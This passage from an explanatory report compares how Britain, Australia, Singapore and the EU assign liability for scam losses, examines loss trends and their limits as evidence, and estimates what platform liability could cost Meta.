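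Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework, which covers banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms such as social media, in February 2025. Firms must take "reasonable steps" against scams, and a code for each industry will set out what those steps are, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*. *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*, an analysis by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, says a victim may be entitled to compensation if a firm did not have the required controls.

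The British rules make a bank pay even if it did everything right, so any new check that prevents fraud saves the bank money. An Australian bank that follows its code doesn't have to do more, and the victim bears the remaining loss. The Australian approach gives customers more reason to be careful, but someone has to decide in each disputed case whether the firm did enough. Its great advantage is that it can make platforms compensate victims too.

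The draft codes directly address fake endorsements. They would require firms to have reasonable systems to stop scammers from misusing a person's likeness or a company's brand, according to Mallesons' *Countdown to the SPF* (2026). A breach could bring a penalty of up to A$50 million, and victims could sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

The government has also proposed automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000. This would help most scam victims, since the median reported loss was A$400 in 2025. It would cover the first deposit in a fake-celebrity scam, but not the much larger sums that usually follow.

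Most of the duties begin on 31 March 2027 (ASIC, *Scams Prevention Framework*). The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), an independent body that settles disputes, will start hearing complaints under the framework that month, according to *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (Martin, 2026).

AFCA can already make banks pay in some cases. In April 2026 it ordered Bendigo and Adelaide Bank to refund A$475,000 to customers who had brought in a scammer's payment instructions. The document carried one bank's logo but another bank's account number. AFCA decided that Bendigo should have resolved the mismatch before sending the money. A celebrity scam may not involve such an obvious error for the bank to catch.

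### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, doesn't cover investment scams, because someone who sends money to a fake trading platform has authorised the payment. The framework applies when a scammer uses a fake website or message to steal a customer's login details and then takes money without permission. The bank pays if it failed in certain duties, such as sending real-time alerts. If the bank met its duties but a telecoms company failed in its own, for instance by not filtering scam texts, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

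Negotiators for the European Parliament and EU member states agreed on new payment rules in November 2025. A bank will have to refund a customer if the bank lacked proper fraud controls or if the scammer posed as the bank. A platform will have to compensate a bank that has refunded a customer, but only if the platform was told about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. Financial advertisers will also have to show the largest platforms and search engines that they are legally authorized to offer their services. The rules have a long transition period and don't apply yet.

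Under these rules, a platform is liable for a fake-celebrity scam only if the bank owes the victim a refund and someone has already reported the ad. The bank probably won't owe a refund if its controls were adequate. The platform also owes nothing if the ad runs for two days and disappears before anyone reports it.

| Place | Who may have to pay | Does it cover a fake-celebrity investment scam? | Status in December 2026 |
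|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The sending and receiving firms, half each | Yes, for transfers between British accounts, but not to crypto exchanges | In force since October 2024 |
| Australia | A bank, telecoms company or platform that failed in its duties | Yes, if one of them failed | Most duties start in March 2027 |
| Singapore | A bank or telecoms company that failed in its duties | No | In force since December 2024 |
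| EU | The bank, which may recover the money from a platform | Only if the bank lacked proper controls | Agreed but not yet applied |

Britain may change its rules again. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026. UK Finance, which represents the banks, wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for fraud prevention. The banks would obviously benefit, but their complaint is fair, because 58 per cent of push payment cases and 33 per cent of losses in the first half of 2026 started on online platforms, and the refund rules cost those platforms nothing.

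### What the loss trends can show

| Place and type of loss | Before liability rules applied | After |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, investment fraud | £107.8 million in 2023, about £158 million in 2024 | £221.5 million in 2025, £126.3 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Australia, all scams | A$2.7 billion in 2023, A$2.03 billion in 2024, A$2.18 billion in 2025 | Not yet in force |
| Singapore, all scams | About S$1.1 billion in 2024 | More than S$500 million in the first half of 2025, S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026 |
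| European Economic Area, all payment fraud | €3.5 billion in 2023, €4.2 billion in 2024 | Not yet in force |

The British refunds began in October 2024, so the 2024 figure includes a few months under the new rules. The European figures come from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank.

In the table, losses rose in the one country that requires refunds. They fell in Australia in 2024, before parliament had passed its law, and in Singapore, whose rules don't cover investment scams. At first sight, this pattern makes refunds look useless or even harmful.

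The Singapore figures show why the table shouldn't be read this way. Singapore's liability rules can't have reduced investment fraud directly, so if those losses fell, something else was responsible. One possible cause is the power police gained in July 2025 to have banks restrict the account of someone who refuses to believe they are being scammed. Britain's rise could also have causes unrelated to refunds. Governments are also more likely to pass strict laws when fraud is already growing, which makes the laws look less effective than they are.

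In Australia, total scam losses rose by 7.8 per cent in 2025, after parliament had passed the law but before firms had to comply. Investment scam losses fell by 11.4 per cent, so losses to all other scams must have risen by about a quarter. These totals don't support the claim that the law failed, or that firms preparing for it early caused the fall in investment losses.

A comparison within one country would be more informative. Researchers could compare British transfers that qualify for refunds with those that don't, using the date each victim paid, but they would still have to allow for displacement. If scammers moved £20 million from covered payments to crypto exchanges, covered losses would fall by £20 million and uncovered losses would rise by the same amount. The gap between them would change by £40 million even though total losses had not changed.

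### What liability would cost Meta

None of these countries yet makes platforms pay victims' losses, so there are no results to measure. The best clue is an internal Meta analysis described by Carrier Management. It estimates that being liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company as much as $9.3 billion.

The estimate is about 12 times what British banks recorded for all push payment fraud in 2025. Meta's staff must have expected very large losses in the rest of Europe, or included unreported losses, several years of losses or other costs. The estimate is also an upper limit for a law that would make Meta generally liable. The EU's version should cost far less, because it covers only content that someone has reported to the platform.

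Even so, $9.3 billion is more than nine times the largest penalty that Meta's staff expected over scam ads, and more than the $7 billion a year the company was earning worldwide from ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta can treat a fine smaller than its revenue from the ads as a business expense. Full liability would make the company lose money on many of those ads, and the amount it owed would grow with the harm they did.

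Liability might not be enough to make Meta verify every advertiser, though. If verification cut the $9.3 billion by 29 per cent, the largest immediate fall in scam ads in Meta's tests, Meta would save about $2.7 billion, but verifying advertisers worldwide could cost it much more than that in lost revenue. Meta would be better off financially if it verified advertisers only in Europe and Britain, which would push some of the scam ads towards people elsewhere.

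The EU rules would mainly encourage platforms to respond quickly to reports of scam ads. If Meta dismissed valid reports of these ads as often as it once dismissed valid reports of scam messages, it could have to repay banks for the losses. But the rules would give Meta much less reason to look for scam ads that nobody has reported.

Meta's cheapest way to avoid the $9.3 billion is to keep a strict law from passing. Meta gave scams the highest possible score in its 2025 ranking of risks to the company, and its policy staff boasted about stalling regulation in Europe, Britain and Singapore. In Hong Kong, they helped regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter. A Meta lobbyist then told colleagues that the regulators had dropped wording that would have forced the company to verify financial advertisers, and that the final text "does not introduce new commitments".
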